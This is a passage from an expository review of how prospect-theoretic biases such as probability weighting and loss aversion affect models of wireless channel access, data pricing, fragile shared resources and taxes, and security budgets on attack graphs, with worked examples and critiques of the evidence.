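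In the long run, this process favours one of the two equilibria. Wang and colleagues show that the probability of finding the whole network there rises with β and also with the number of links. If N agents have K neighbours each, the probability is at least

(1 / (1 + exp(−βK|½ − θ|)))^N.

For 14 agents and θ = 0.3, a 90% guarantee requires a precision of about 12 when each agent has two neighbours, but only about 3 when each has eight. Spreading a fixed number of links evenly is best when β is small and, under some technical conditions, when the network is very large. For cases in between, Wang and colleagues prove only that an even spread maximises a lower bound on the probability.

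This seems to conflict with the case of the phone owners, whose reactions to each other made things worse. The results differ because every small error changes a price but may not change a yes-or-no choice. For example, an agent whose eight neighbours are all taking part still has a strong reason to join if one of them mistakenly drops out.

However, much of the benefit may come from higher stakes. Payoffs in this model add up over neighbours, so an agent with twice as many neighbours has twice as much to gain or lose from each choice. Under the logit rule, doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling the precision. If agents received the average over their neighbours instead, the guarantee would not depend on K. A designer who adds links without raising each user's stakes therefore can't count on the improvement.

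The favoured equilibrium is the less risky one, which is everyone joining if θ is below ½ and everyone staying out if θ is above ½. It isn't always the better one. At θ = 0.7, each agent would earn 0.3 per neighbour if they all joined and nothing if they all stayed out. The network still drifts towards staying out, and extra links make it do so more reliably.

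## Sharing a wireless channel and pricing an unreliable data service

The random errors in the price negotiation pushed decisions up as often as down. Research on wireless users has concentrated on an error with a definite direction, the probability weighting of prospect theory. A phone's transmission over a shared channel may collide with another phone's, and a customer who pays for a data plan may not get the advertised speed. People who give these chances the wrong weight will transmit or subscribe differently from what the designer expects. A group at Rutgers University has modelled both decisions and concludes that the network performs worse in each case. That conclusion depends on whether people overweight or underweight these chances, and the evidence on that is weak.

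### A game about how often to transmit

In *When Users Interfere with Protocols*, Li and Mandayam (2014) model selfish users who share one radio channel. In each time slot, a user either transmits or waits, and each user chooses how often to transmit. A successful transmission earns a reward but uses energy. A failed one uses energy and incurs a delay penalty, while waiting incurs only the delay penalty. Li and Mandayam prove that, under mild conditions, the system has lower throughput, longer delays and higher energy use when users deviate from expected utility theory.

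Suppose Ana's and Ben's phones share a channel, and a transmission succeeds only if the other phone waits. A delivered packet is worth 1, each attempt uses energy worth 0.2, and there is no penalty for delay. Transmitting alone is then worth 0.8, a collision −0.2 and waiting 0. If Ben transmits with probability p, transmitting earns Ana 0.8(1 − p) − 0.2p = 0.8 − p on average, so she is indifferent between transmitting and waiting when p is 0.8. The same is true for Ben, so in the equilibrium where both randomise, each transmits in 80% of slots.

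Now Ana weights probabilities by Prelec's formula with α = 0.585, while Ben uses the true probabilities. When Ben transmits 80% of the time, Ana treats the 20% chance of a clear channel as 27% and the 80% chance of a collision as 66%. Transmitting now looks profitable to her (0.27 × 0.8 is more than 0.66 × 0.2), and she becomes indifferent only if Ben transmits about 90% of the time. Ana's own rate stays at 80%, because it has to keep Ben indifferent and he hasn't changed.

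| | Neither distorts | Only Ana distorts | Both distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana transmits | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Ben transmits | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Ana's packets per slot | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Ben's packets per slot | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Total packets per slot | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Total attempts per slot | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.81 |

Mandayam's slides for a talk on the work show the same general pattern. The user who follows expected utility gets more throughput and less delay but spends more energy, while the other user gets less throughput and more delay. The system as a whole does worse on all three measures. If both users distort probabilities, the one who distorts them less gets more throughput.

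When only Ana distorts, the value of Ben's extra packets exactly offsets the extra energy he uses, so his average payoff stays at zero, the same as if he had switched his phone off. Ana's falls to about −0.08 per slot. If both distort, each loses about 0.09 per slot.

In this example, the distortion wastes energy only if the penalty for a transmission attempt is less than half the value of a delivered packet. If the penalty is 0.8 instead of 0.2, each user transmits 20% of the time without distortion and about 10% with it. Throughput falls as before, but so does energy use.

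Weighting also has no effect on two other equilibria of the same game, in which one user always transmits and the other never does, because neither user faces any uncertainty to misjudge. These equilibria are unfair, but they deliver a packet in every slot.

It is also strange that Ben changes his behaviour when Ana is the one who misjudges the odds. This follows from the logic of randomised equilibrium, but people often don't behave that way. Goeree and Holt quadrupled one of a player's payoffs in matching pennies, which in equilibrium should have left that player's choices at 50–50. Instead, the share choosing the better-paid action rose from 48% to 96%. If Ana and Ben behaved like the players in that experiment, Ana would be the one to transmit more.

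Li and Mandayam have in mind programmable radios whose owners can change how aggressively the device behaves, since nobody decides slot by slot whether to transmit. In slides, Mandayam calls the game a "toy problem", and it comes with no data from human subjects. Most of the analysis covers two players, with an extension to larger groups of identical players. In *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria*, Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2025) still describe the use of prospect theory in games as being in its early stages.

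### When the distortion hardly matters

Designers of these systems mostly still assume selfish, rational users. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective for Efficient Modern Random Access* (2024), for example, has users choose how many times to repeat a packet, and tunes their rewards so that the Nash equilibrium gives nearly the best possible throughput. This kind of design might seem especially vulnerable to probability weighting.

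In the simpler game above, the distortion does no harm if the designer adds a fee that raises the cost of an attempt to 0.5. Each user then transmits half the time, which gives the highest throughput two identical users can reach by randomising. The chance of a clear channel and the chance of a collision are both one half, so Ana gives them the same weight and her distortion cancels out. With a very large number of users the cancellation is only partial, but if each one weights the chance that the channel is clear with α = 0.585, total throughput is only about 1.4% below its maximum. The distortion did so much damage in the first example because the channel was already badly congested. It would take a separate calculation to find out whether the loss is also small in a game with repeated packets.

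Some departures from greedy behaviour can even help. *Stochastic loss aversion for random medium access* (Kesidis and Jin, 2012) models users of a similar channel who are greedy but also loss averse, with loss aversion that is partly random. Purely greedy users can end up in deadlock, where everyone keeps transmitting and nothing gets through. The randomness moves users around the possible combinations of transmission rates and makes them more likely to reach, within a given time, an equilibrium where nobody can do better without making someone else worse off.

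### An offer with a service guarantee

The second line of work concerns a customer's decision to subscribe, which a person actually makes. *Prospect Pricing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2015) studies a provider that leases spare frequencies from their licence holders and sells internet access over them. (A cognitive radio can find and use whatever frequencies are free at the moment.) The provider can't guarantee the advertised speed because of interference and fading signals.

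The provider moves first, offering a data rate at a price and dividing its bandwidth among the users. The more bandwidth a user gets, the higher their service guarantee, which is the probability that the connection delivers the advertised rate. Users know their guarantees when they decide whether to accept the offer. A user who accepts pays whether or not the connection delivers the rate, but gets the full benefit if it does and none otherwise.

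Suppose a working connection is worth $50 a month to Ana and the price is $40. With a 90% guarantee, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 50 = $45, so she accepts. But if she weights the guarantee with α = 0.585, she treats 90% as only 76%. The offer is worth about $38 to her, and she refuses. The provider can get her to accept by cutting the price to $38 or raising the guarantee to about 93%.

However, a refusal doesn't show that Ana distorts probabilities, because loss aversion alone could explain it, and the model leaves that out. If she sees a working month as a gain of $10 and a failed one as a loss of $40, and losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, the offer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2.25 × 0.1 × 40 = 0 to her even with undistorted probabilities. Any lower guarantee would make her refuse. Ordinary risk aversion might also lead a user to refuse, and the model leaves that out too by treating all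 rational users as risk neutral.

The rational design is also fragile because the provider, to make the most money, gives each user barely more bandwidth than the user would accept. This fragility has little to do with psychology, since a small overestimate of what the connection is worth to the user would lead to a refusal, just as any underweighting would. *Impact of End-User Behavior on User/Network Association in HetNets* (Yousefvand, Hajimirsadeghi and Mandayam, 2018) finds a similar problem when a cellular provider and a WiFi provider compete for a customer who can subscribe to either or both. Each provider trims its offer until the expected data rate exactly equals the customer's minimum. Any underweighting then puts each offer below the minimum, and the equilibria in which the customer uses only one provider disappear. Providers could avoid much of this by leaving a margin for error,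 even without a theory of why customers might refuse.

### What the provider can do about refusals

Yang and colleagues call their remedy prospect pricing. The provider sets a new price that accounts for the weighting, and may change other parts of the offer.

A price cut alone keeps every customer but always loses money. All users pay the same price, so the price has to be low enough for the user who now values the offer least. Yang and Mandayam (2014) prove in *Impact of End-User Decisions on Pricing in Wireless Networks* that the loss per user is at least the largest gap between the old price and what any user would now pay. Moving bandwidth from one user to another can reduce that gap but can't eliminate it. To earn the same from the same users at the same rate, the provider would have to charge the old price, and by assumption it doesn't have enough bandwidth to make every user accept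 that price.

The provider can also drop its most expensive customers and share their bandwidth among the rest. Suppose it has ten customers paying $40 and drops one. The other nine must each pay about $44.40 to make up the revenue (ignoring the small saving from serving fewer people). If they are like Ana, they will pay that only for a guarantee of about 97%. With fifty customers, the price must rise by only about 2% when one is dropped, so this works much better in a large group.

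Leasing more bandwidth raises everyone's guarantee, but the provider has to recover the cost through the price. The remaining option is to change the data rate. A slower connection is worth less to the customer, but it is cheaper to supply and easier to guarantee. Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which dropping customers, changing total bandwidth or changing the rate fully restores the lost revenue. If α is too low, none of these is enough on its own.

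### The ten-user simulation

Yang and colleagues simulated ten users scattered within 800 metres of a base station. The provider had about 14 megahertz of bandwidth and offered about 7 megabits per second. It gave each user 10% more bandwidth than a rational user would need in order to accept the service. Under the paper's price and benefit formulas, the price at that data rate is about 90% of the value of a working connection, so a rational user accepts any guarantee above roughly 90%.

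The 10% margin protected the provider as long as α was at least 0.94. Below that, the provider lost revenue unless it changed more than the price. It could recover all the lost revenue by also changing the total bandwidth, as long as α was above about 0.89. Dropping one of the ten customers worked only when α was at least 0.96. Changing the data rate worked best, partly because Yang and colleagues had made the data rate more expensive to supply than bandwidth.

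An α of 0.89 is a very mild distortion that turns a 90% guarantee into a weight of 0.87. Gambling experiments usually give estimates of α well below 0.89. At 0.65, the value used earlier for the Allais problem, the weight is 0.79. With α = 0.585, these users would want a guarantee of about 98% before they paid the original price, so the provider would have to prevent about four fifths of the outages that rational users would accept. If real customers distort probabilities that much, the simulated provider can't recover its lost revenue by buying bandwidth.

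But the threshold of 0.89 is the point where the provider's loss from the distortion equals its gain from redesigning the offer, so it does not separate harmless distortions from harmful ones. When α is above 0.89, the provider earns more than it originally did, but only because the original offer was not the most profitable combination of price and bandwidth available to it. If it had been free to redesign the offer for fully rational customers, it would have earned still more. If customers underweight every guarantee the provider might offer, the most it can earn from them is always less than it could earn from rational customers.

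### Does a video rating measure a decision weight?

The value 0.585 comes from an experiment in the same paper by Yang and colleagues. They had 23 psychology students watch an hour of video on a laptop, split into 30 two-minute segments. The researchers varied the wireless connection's packet loss and delay between segments, which made the picture stop and stutter to different degrees, and the students rated the quality of each segment from 1 to 4.

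The researchers then converted the number of frames the player decoded per second into the probability that any given frame appeared. For the corresponding weight, they used the average ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The plot of weight against probability had the familiar shape, with weights too high for low probabilities and too low for high ones. Prelec's formula fitted it best with α at about 0.585.

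Deriving a decision weight from a video rating is hard to justify. Researchers normally infer decision weights from choices. These students only watched a video and rated its quality, without making any choices, paying anything or being told any odds. A video missing 10% of its frames is also very different from a service that fails completely one time in ten. A viewer may barely notice the missing frames, while in the pricing model a customer whose connection falls short gets no benefit. If the ratings didn't rise in proportion to the frame rate, the simplest explanation is that the value of a smoother picture doesn't either, which is a preference a rational user can have.

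A rating scale can also produce this shape by itself. Suppose every student perceives quality perfectly but marks the neighbouring number by mistake one time in five. A perfect segment can only get a 4 or a 3, so it averages 3.8, and the worst segment averages 1.2. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these averages are 0.93 and 0.07, although no one has misjudged the quality. Something like this may have happened, because Yang and colleagues report that the students marked down even perfect video. Prelec's formula always gives a certainty a weight of exactly 1, so no value of α can reproduce those lower marks.

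Yang and colleagues call the rescaling a first cut, and say they plan larger data sets and more careful mappings. Park, a co-author whose master's thesis covers the same work, goes further and presents the experiments as showing how users evaluate uncertainty in wireless service. WINLAB's *End-User Behavior and Prospect Pricing in Wireless Data Networks*, a list of publications from the project, includes a follow-up on the psychology of video quality that was still "to be submitted" in 2019.

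A more direct test would be easy to run. The researchers could offer people real data plans with different prices and guarantees and record which ones they accept. They would still have to separate probability weighting from loss aversion and risk aversion, but they would be measuring the decision the model is about.

### Risks people read about and risks they experience

Even a good estimate from gambles might not apply to phone users, because people in gambling experiments are usually shown the odds. In *Prospect Theory for Human-Centric Communications*, Luo, Dang and colleagues (2019) propose applying the standard weighting curve to the chances of outages, errors, collisions and handovers between base stations. They suggest that most people would pay much more to cut the rate of dropped calls from 5% to zero than from 55% to 50%. This is consistent with the curve, which at α = 0.585 gives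 the first change about five times the decision weight of the second. But their example is a thought experiment that states the percentages, whereas phone users seldom see such figures and learn how often calls drop by making calls.

People who learn odds from experience often behave as if they give rare events too little weight. The best-known demonstration is *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004). Some students read a description of two options. Others saw only two buttons, and could press each as often as they liked to see a sample outcome before making one real choice. One problem offered an 80% chance of 4 or a sure 3, and 36% of those who read the odds chose the gamble, against 88% of those who sampled. Another offered a 10% chance of 32 or a sure 3, and 48% of the readers chose the gamble, against 20% of the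 samplers. In both problems the samplers chose as if they gave little weight to the rarer outcome, which was nothing in the first and 32 in the second.

The first problem is much like a subscription that fails one time in five. Most people who read about the failures avoided the risky option, as prospect pricing assumes, but nearly everyone who had tried the risky option chose it.

Fox and Hadar (2006) replied in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory* that the samplers need not have weighted anything differently. The samplers typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, perhaps seven times per button. Seven draws have a 48% chance of missing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time, and people can hardly give much weight to an outcome they have never seen. Fox and Hadar found that prospect theory predicted the choices well once they used the frequencies each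 person had seen.

That explains a lot of the gap but probably not all of it. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause. A gap remained after they had practically eliminated sampling error, and there were signs that people weighted described and experienced probabilities differently when choosing between a risky option and a safe one, which is the choice a data subscriber faces.

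The two explanations lead to different predictions about long-standing customers. If a service fails 10% of the time, someone who tries it once a day has a 48% chance of seeing no failures in a week, but only a 4% chance of seeing none in a month. If people underweight outages only because their samples are small, they would do so during a free trial and correct themselves within weeks. They would continue to underweight outages if experience also changes the weights.

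The defence that prospect pricing's customers know the odds seems fair for a first purchase but less convincing for a renewal. Yang and colleagues took the idea from a US Federal Communications Commission programme that measures and publishes the speeds providers actually deliver, and someone who reads those figures before signing up is deciding from a description. A customer who is renewing has also used the service. *Effects of Feedback and Complexity on Repeated Decisions from Description* (Lejarraga and Gonzalez, 2011) gave people the odds and also showed them the result of each choice, and they ended up choosing much like people who had seen only the results. The defence also doesn't support the estimate of α, because the students in the video study watched the video and never saw a percentage.

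The standard curve is even harder to justify in the random access game, since a user could learn the chance of a collision only through repeated attempts. Prelec's formula underweights rare events when α is above 1. With α = 1.5 for both users and an energy cost of 0.2, each transmits about 74% of the time instead of 80%, and total throughput rises from 0.32 to 0.39 packets per slot, so the users' irrationality now helps the network. The pricing advice reverses too. Ana values the $50 connection with its 90% guarantee at about $48, so a provider that had cut its price to $38 to allow for her psychology would be charging $10 a month less than she would pay.

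## A shared resource that fails when it is overused

The data customers faced a risk that their provider had set, but in other shared systems the users create the risk together. The more data they send to a server, the more likely it is to crash, and the more fish they take from a lake, the more likely the fish are to die out. In both cases, everyone who relied on the resource loses. Economists use the term "common-pool resource" for something that many people can draw on, where whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others.

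In a simple model, loss aversion makes the users of such a resource more careful. But people differ in how much they mind losses, and in a large group the ones who mind least end up using most of the resource. Total use can then be close to what the rational model predicts.

### The fragile commons game

Hota, Garg and Sundaram (2016), in *Fragility of the commons under prospect-theoretic risk attitudes*, analyse a game with n users who share a resource. User i puts in an amount x_i of something such as money, traffic or fishing effort. The resource fails with probability p(X), which grows with total use X. Each user earns a return r(X) per unit if the resource survives and loses everything they put in if it fails.

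Users judge both results against not using the resource at all, so a return is a gain and a failure is a loss. A user values success at (r(X)·x_i)^α and failure at −k·x_i^α, where k is loss aversion and an α below 1 makes each additional unit count for less. The expected value is

x_i^α · [r(X)^α (1 − p(X)) − k p(X)].

Apart from this value function, the users are fully rational. They know the odds and one another's preferences, and they choose best responses. The model leaves out probability weighting.

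The follow-up paper *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes* (Hota and Sundaram, 2018) gives conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium in which no user randomises. The failure probability must rise at a constant or increasing rate and reach 1 when total use reaches 1. The return must be positive, concave (its curve may bend downwards but not upwards), and either always rising or always falling with use. Near an equilibrium, the amount each user wants to put in then falls as total use grows. The sum of these amounts falls too, so it can equal total use at only one point.

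### A case simple enough to solve by hand

Hota, Garg and Sundaram, in *Resource Sharing Games with Failures and Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes*, an earlier version of the work, solve the game exactly for a constant return r, a failure probability equal to total use, and α = 1. The expected value is then x_i[r − (r + k_i)X], and each active user's best choice satisfies

x_i + X = r/(r + k_i).

Adding up these equations for n identical users gives

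X = [r/(r + k)] · [n/(n + 1)].

When r = 2, one risk-neutral user (k = 1) accepts a 33% chance of failure. Two accept 44% and ten accept 61%, because each ignores the extra risk they impose on the rest. As the group grows, the figure approaches 67%, where using the resource is worth nothing on average. Competition can therefore at most double the failure probability in this example, but it harms the benefits much more, with ten users together getting only about a third of what one would get alone. When the return grows in proportion to use instead of staying constant, competition can raise the failure probability by at most half.

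Fully rational users overuse the resource, and loss aversion reduces the overuse. With a loss-aversion coefficient of k = 2.25, the median estimate from Tversky and Kahneman's gambling experiments, two users accept a 31% probability that the resource fails, compared with 44% for two fully rational users.

The prediction also depends on how users adjust their use. Suppose ten risk-neutral users all start at zero and adjust simultaneously. Each sees an idle resource and puts in a third of a unit, so the total is more than three times the level at which failure is certain. Then everyone withdraws, and the cycle repeats. Hota and colleagues show that users reach the equilibrium if they take turns, or if each responds to an average of the others' past use, similar to the averaging that steadied prices in the fog-computing simulation.

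### One average user can't stand in for a varied group

If two users instead have k = 1 and k = 3.5, their average is still 2.25, but the failure probability rises from 31% to 34%.

The reason is the shape of r/(r + k), which falls steeply when k is small and flattens out as k grows. Lowering one user's k from 2.25 to 1 raises this term from 0.47 to 0.67, while raising the other user's k from 2.25 to 3.5 lowers it only from 0.47 to 0.36. Because the curve is convex, its average over different values of k is always at least as high as its value at the average k, so the bolder user raises the average more than the cautious user lowers it.

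Hota, Garg and Sundaram (2014), in a preprint with the same title as the 2016 paper, report that the resource is always more likely to fail when users differ in loss aversion than when they are identical and have the same average loss aversion. The average has to be the same because use would be higher still if everyone had the boldest user's preferences. They find no clear trend when users differ in α instead.

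The effect here is only three percentage points, but it is larger in bigger groups. The table gives the failure probability for r = 2.

| Users | All risk neutral (k = 1) | All with k = 2.25 | Half with k = 1, half with k = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 31% | 34% |
| 10 | 61% | 43% | 56% |
| 100 | 66% | 47% | 65% |

In the mixed pair, the bold user puts in 0.32 and the cautious one only 0.02. In mixed groups of four or more, the cautious half stop using the resource because the bold half's use makes it too risky for them. The bold half then use most of what the cautious half leave.

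Suppose a designer measures the loss aversion of a hundred such users, finds an average of 2.25, and assigns that value to everyone. The model will predict a 47% chance of failure when the true figure is 65%. A designer who ignored loss aversion and assumed risk neutrality would predict 66%. That prediction is close only because enough users are risk-neutral to make up for the loss-averse users' lower use. If five users in a group of ten had k = 0.5, meaning they minded losses less than they liked gains, those five alone would raise the failure probability to 67%, above the 61% predicted for rational users.

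The designer could instead choose the single k that reproduces the right total. For the mixed pair, that k is about 1.88. But it would wrongly predict that the two users share the resource equally, and it would no longer give the right total if the return changed. At r = 0.5, it gives a failure probability of 14%, while the true figure is 17% because the cautious user has left.

### Does prospect theory predict more failures?

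In Purdue University's *Game theory research reveals fragility of common resources* (2016), Sundaram says people "will over-utilize their resources" compared with what classical models predict. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, a review by Li, Liu and Tu (2026), also reports a significantly higher risk of exhaustion than under neutral preferences.

The worked example gives the opposite result. With α included, total use by identical users is

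X = [r^α/(r^α + k)] · [nα/(1 + nα)].

When r is at least 1, no combination of k ≥ 1 and α ≤ 1 can raise this above the risk-neutral level. With the usual estimates, k = 2.25 and α = 0.88, two users facing r = 2 accept a failure probability of 29%, compared with 44% for risk-neutral users. An α below 1 can increase use when the return is small, because it shrinks a small gain by less than the larger loss. But with these estimates, even a very large group would use the resource more than risk-neutral people only if the return were below about 0.1%. The claim may be true of resources with other return or failure curves, but it isn't a general consequence of loss aversion.

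The abstract of the 2016 paper is worded more carefully. According to it, the resource is more likely to fail with a group than with a single user, and with a varied group than with a uniform one. Neither result compares prospect theory with the rational model.

Li and colleagues offer a different reason to expect overuse. They set the reference point at past consumption, which makes a fishing quota feel like a certain loss. Suppose a fisher used to catching 100 tonnes can accept a cut of 30 or keep fishing with a 33% chance of losing all 100. The gamble loses more on average, 33 tonnes. But at α = 0.88 the cut has a value of −k × 19.9 and the gamble −k × 19.0, so the fisher gambles. Li and colleagues explain that this happens because each additional tonne lost hurts less than the one before. The strength of loss aversion, k, doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies both values.

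The Purdue game, by contrast, sets the reference point at not using the resource, which suits a new user better than someone who already depends on it for a living. Moving the reference point can therefore change prospect theory's prediction from restraint to overuse. Neither source measures what reference point real users have.

### Taxing use

A tax is a standard remedy when people ignore the harm they do to others. In Hota and Sundaram's model, a user pays a tax of t for each unit they put in, so they gain r − t per unit if the resource survives and lose 1 + t per unit if it fails.

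In the example with r = 2, two risk-neutral users need a tax of 0.5 to lower the failure probability from 44% to 33%, the level that gives them the greatest combined benefit before tax. Two users with k = 2.25 respond more strongly because the tax adds to what they lose in a failure. They need a tax of only about 0.35 to get from 31% to their best level, 24%. A tax of 0.5 would lower their failure probability to 21%, and they would use the resource too little.

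Hota and Sundaram prove that when the return falls as use grows, as on a congested network, a higher tax never increases use, whatever the users' k and α. Use also changes smoothly with the tax, so an authority can set the tax to produce any level of use between zero and the untaxed level.

Taxes are less dependable when the return rises with use. A file-sharing platform, for example, becomes more valuable as more people share files, but heavy use may lead the authorities to shut it down. In a three-user example from Hota and Sundaram (2016), *Controlling Human Utilization of Shared Resources via Taxes*, raising the tax from 0 to 4.9 increases the failure probability from about 47% to 48%. The users offset the tax by putting more in to raise the return, and the extra risk barely deters them. In a second example, the failure probability falls from about 17% to 15%, then rises slightly as the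 tax approaches 5.

Neither a risk-neutral population nor most loss-averse ones would use the resource more when the tax rises. This response is possible in theory, but both examples need extreme preferences to produce an effect of about a percentage point. The first sets k at 0.05, so users feel a loss one-twentieth as strongly as an equal gain. The second has k = 1.2 but an α of 0.15, far below the usual estimate of 0.88. Hota and Sundaram prove that with α = 1 and every k at least 1, a higher tax never raises use. They also derive a condition that an authority can check for other values of α.

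Sudden jumps in use are a more practical concern, and they can happen even when users are rational. In Hota and Sundaram's example with two risk-neutral users, use declines gradually until the tax reaches 1.655, then drops from 0.57 to zero, because a platform whose value comes from its users isn't worth joining below a certain size. Differences between users can add further jumps. In another example, one user leaves at a tax of 1.583 and the other puts in more, but total use still falls abruptly from 0.56 to 0.47, so no single tax rate can produce a level between those two. With gain-seeking users (k = 0.05), there can be no tax that produces even the socially best level.

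The convexity that made varied groups riskier also affects how an authority should set tax rates. For users with the same k above 1 and α = 1, Hota and Sundaram prove that charging different rates never produces lower use than charging everyone the average rate. In the example with k = 2.25, taxing one user at 0.69 and the other at nothing gives a failure probability of 24.2%, compared with 23.5% if both pay 0.35. For risk-neutral users, the two schemes produce the same total use as long as both keep using the resource. Equal rates may not avoid this effect if one user has come to regard the tax as a normal cost and another feels it as a loss, because in the model they respond as if they were paying different rates.

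### Several resources, edge servers and 5G

Most users have more than one server or radio channel to choose from. In *A Fragile multi-CPR Game* (CPR stands for common-pool resource), Pelekis, Promponas and colleagues (2021) let each user divide one unit among several resources that fail independently. They prove that a generalised Nash equilibrium exists. This is a weaker kind of equilibrium than before, because each user does as well as possible only within limits that may depend on what the others do. As worded, the theorem guarantees only that some set of limits works, and limits that left everyone a single option would satisfy it trivially. The proof is more informative because it uses a range of choices where each user's expected value is concave.

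Pelekis and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique only when there is one resource. They conjecture that the number of equilibria is finite when there are more. They show that, if there are at least as many users as resources, the equilibria take up zero volume in the space of possible choices, but there could still be infinitely many of them. A designer who moves from one server to several may therefore no longer be able to predict a single outcome.

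The extension also assumes that people judge the result of each resource separately. Suppose a user with k = 2.25 and α = 1 puts 0.1 into each of two servers with a return of 2. If one fails and the other survives, the user gains 0.2 and loses 0.1. That is a net gain of 0.1, but the model scores it as 0.2 − 0.225, a small loss. Someone who judged the total would use risky servers more freely.

Engineers have applied the same idea to edge servers, which are nearby computers that take over heavy tasks from users' phones. *Risk-Aware Data Offloading in Multi-Server Multi-Access Edge Computing Environment* (Apostolopoulos, Tsiropoulou and Papavassiliou, 2020) models users who decide how much data to send to each of several shared servers. *Data Offloading in UAV-Assisted Multi-Access Edge Computing Systems Under Resource Uncertainty* (Apostolopoulos, Fragkos and colleagues, 2023) puts some of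 the servers on drones. The drones may give better results than computing on the phone or on the ground, but those results are less certain. *Price and Risk Awareness for Data Offloading Decision-Making in Edge Computing Systems* (Mitsis, Tsiropoulou and Papavassiliou, 2022) models such users together with the prices that servers charge.

Other papers, from 2019, apply the game to crowded 5G spectrum. The shared band is the fragile resource, and a phone that sends more over it adds to the interference that can make everyone's transmissions fail. A band with a lower but dependable data rate could be the safe alternative.

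In both applications, software on the phone would normally decide how much to send. Its designer could make it risk neutral, unless the designer wants it to reflect how the owner feels about failed tasks. The game describes human behaviour more directly when people make the choice themselves, for example by picking a cheaper service that is known to fail at busy times.

The failure curve is uncertain too. *Resilient Edge Service Placement under Demand and Node Failure Uncertainties*, a 2021 paper on where to place edge services, points out that server failure probabilities can be hard to obtain in practice. Users who don't know the curve can't calculate the equilibrium, regardless of how they feel about losses.

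### Evidence from people

The results on the fragile commons game, including those on taxes, are mathematical, and the papers that prove them report no experiments with people playing the game. The loss aversion value of 2.25 comes from experiments in which nobody's choice could make a gamble riskier for anyone else. The values of α in the tax examples are illustrations, and nobody estimated the return or failure curves from a real system.

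Some research with human participants addresses related questions. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, by Manghi and Di Cagno, reports an experiment that uses prospect theory to study catastrophic risk. Hota and Sundaram also point to resource dilemma games, in which people request shares of a pool of unknown size and all get nothing if the requests exceed it. The mathematics is closely related, but a player who gets nothing may not feel the same as one who loses money they already had.

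A direct experiment would first measure each person's k with gambles, then put people in groups with a known return and failure curve and test whether k predicts how much each person uses. The experimenters would also have to ask what each person expected the others to do, because a low total could come from loss aversion, ordinary risk aversion or overestimating how much others will take.

Repeated play offers another explanation, because even fully rational users can hold back if they expect to meet again. Li and colleagues note that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found many communities managing shared resources successfully through their own rules, monitoring and penalties. In the example with r = 2, two risk-neutral users can keep the failure probability at 33% by each threatening to return to the 44% equilibrium for good if the other takes more than the agreed share. The threat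 works as long as each values a payoff in the next round at least 53% as much as the same payoff now. If they kept to the agreement, an observer who assumed a one-off game would see them using less than predicted and could mistake their restraint for loss aversion.

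## Spreading a security budget over a network

The manager of a computer network must decide how to spend a limited security budget against an attacker who looks for the weakest way in. In theory, probability weighting makes managers spend part of the budget where it achieves little. Students playing the manager in a laboratory did spread their budgets too thinly, but probability weighting seems to explain only part of this.

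### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a map of the ways an intruder could reach something valuable. Each node is an asset, such as a password, a web server or the software that controls a generator. An arrow, or edge, from one node to another means an intruder who holds the first asset can use it to attack the second.

Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, give each edge a probability that an attack along it succeeds. The defender lowers that probability by spending money on the edge. In the version they analyse most closely, spending x multiplies the probability by e^(−x), so each unit of money cuts the attacker's chance at that step by 63%. An attack succeeds only if every step does. If every step would succeed for certain without protection, the attacker's chance along a whole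 path is

e^(−total spent on the path).

The attacker chooses the path with the highest chance of success, and a single failed step ends the attack. Assuming that the attacker always finds the best path is cautious, but assuming that they give up after one failure understates the risk, because a real intruder can often try another way in. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) analyses attackers who change course during the attack instead of fixing a path beforehand.

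### Why a rational defender concentrates the money

Only the total spending on each path matters, so a rational defender wants to make the smallest total as large as possible. The cheapest way to do this is to spend on a minimum cut, which is the smallest set of edges that every path must cross.

Suppose the smallest cut has two edges and the budget is 6. Spending 3 on each edge puts at least 3 on every path, and the attack succeeds with probability e^(−3), or about 5%. No other plan can do better. A network whose smallest cut has two edges also has two paths with no edge in common, by a standard theorem about graphs. The defender can't spend more than 6 on those two paths together, so at least one of them gets 3 or less. Abdallah and colleagues use this argument to prove that dividing the budget equally over a smallest cut is always optimal if the unprotected paths are equally risky.

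In the main example, the smallest cut is one edge. The attacker crosses a first edge, then takes either of two parallel routes with two edges each, and then crosses a last edge to reach the target. Every attack uses the first and last edges, so a rational defender with a budget of 6 spends all of it on those two, split in any proportion. The attack then succeeds with probability e^(−6), or 0.25%.

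Now suppose the defender weights the probability on each edge by Prelec's formula, which turns a true probability of e^(−x) into exp(−x^α). With α = 0.5, the defender judges a path's protection by adding up the square roots of the amounts spent on its edges. The first bit of money spent on an unprotected edge then looks much more effective than it is. Spending 0.01 lowers the true probability from 100% to 99%, but the defender treats 99% as 90%.

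Protecting a parallel stage costs twice as much as protecting an end stage, because both routes need the same protection. The defender therefore adds money to the parallel edges only until another unit there seems twice as effective as another unit on an end edge. With square roots, this happens when a parallel edge has a quarter as much money as an end edge. Each end edge gets 2 and each of the four parallel edges gets 0.5.

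| | Rational plan | Plan with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each end edge | 3 | 2 |
| Each parallel edge | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total on each path | 6 | 5 |
| True chance that the attack succeeds | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| The same chance as the biased defender sees it | 3.1% | 1.4% |

The biased defender believes that spreading the money more than halves the risk, when it actually makes the risk 2.7 times as high.

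### How much harm the weighting does

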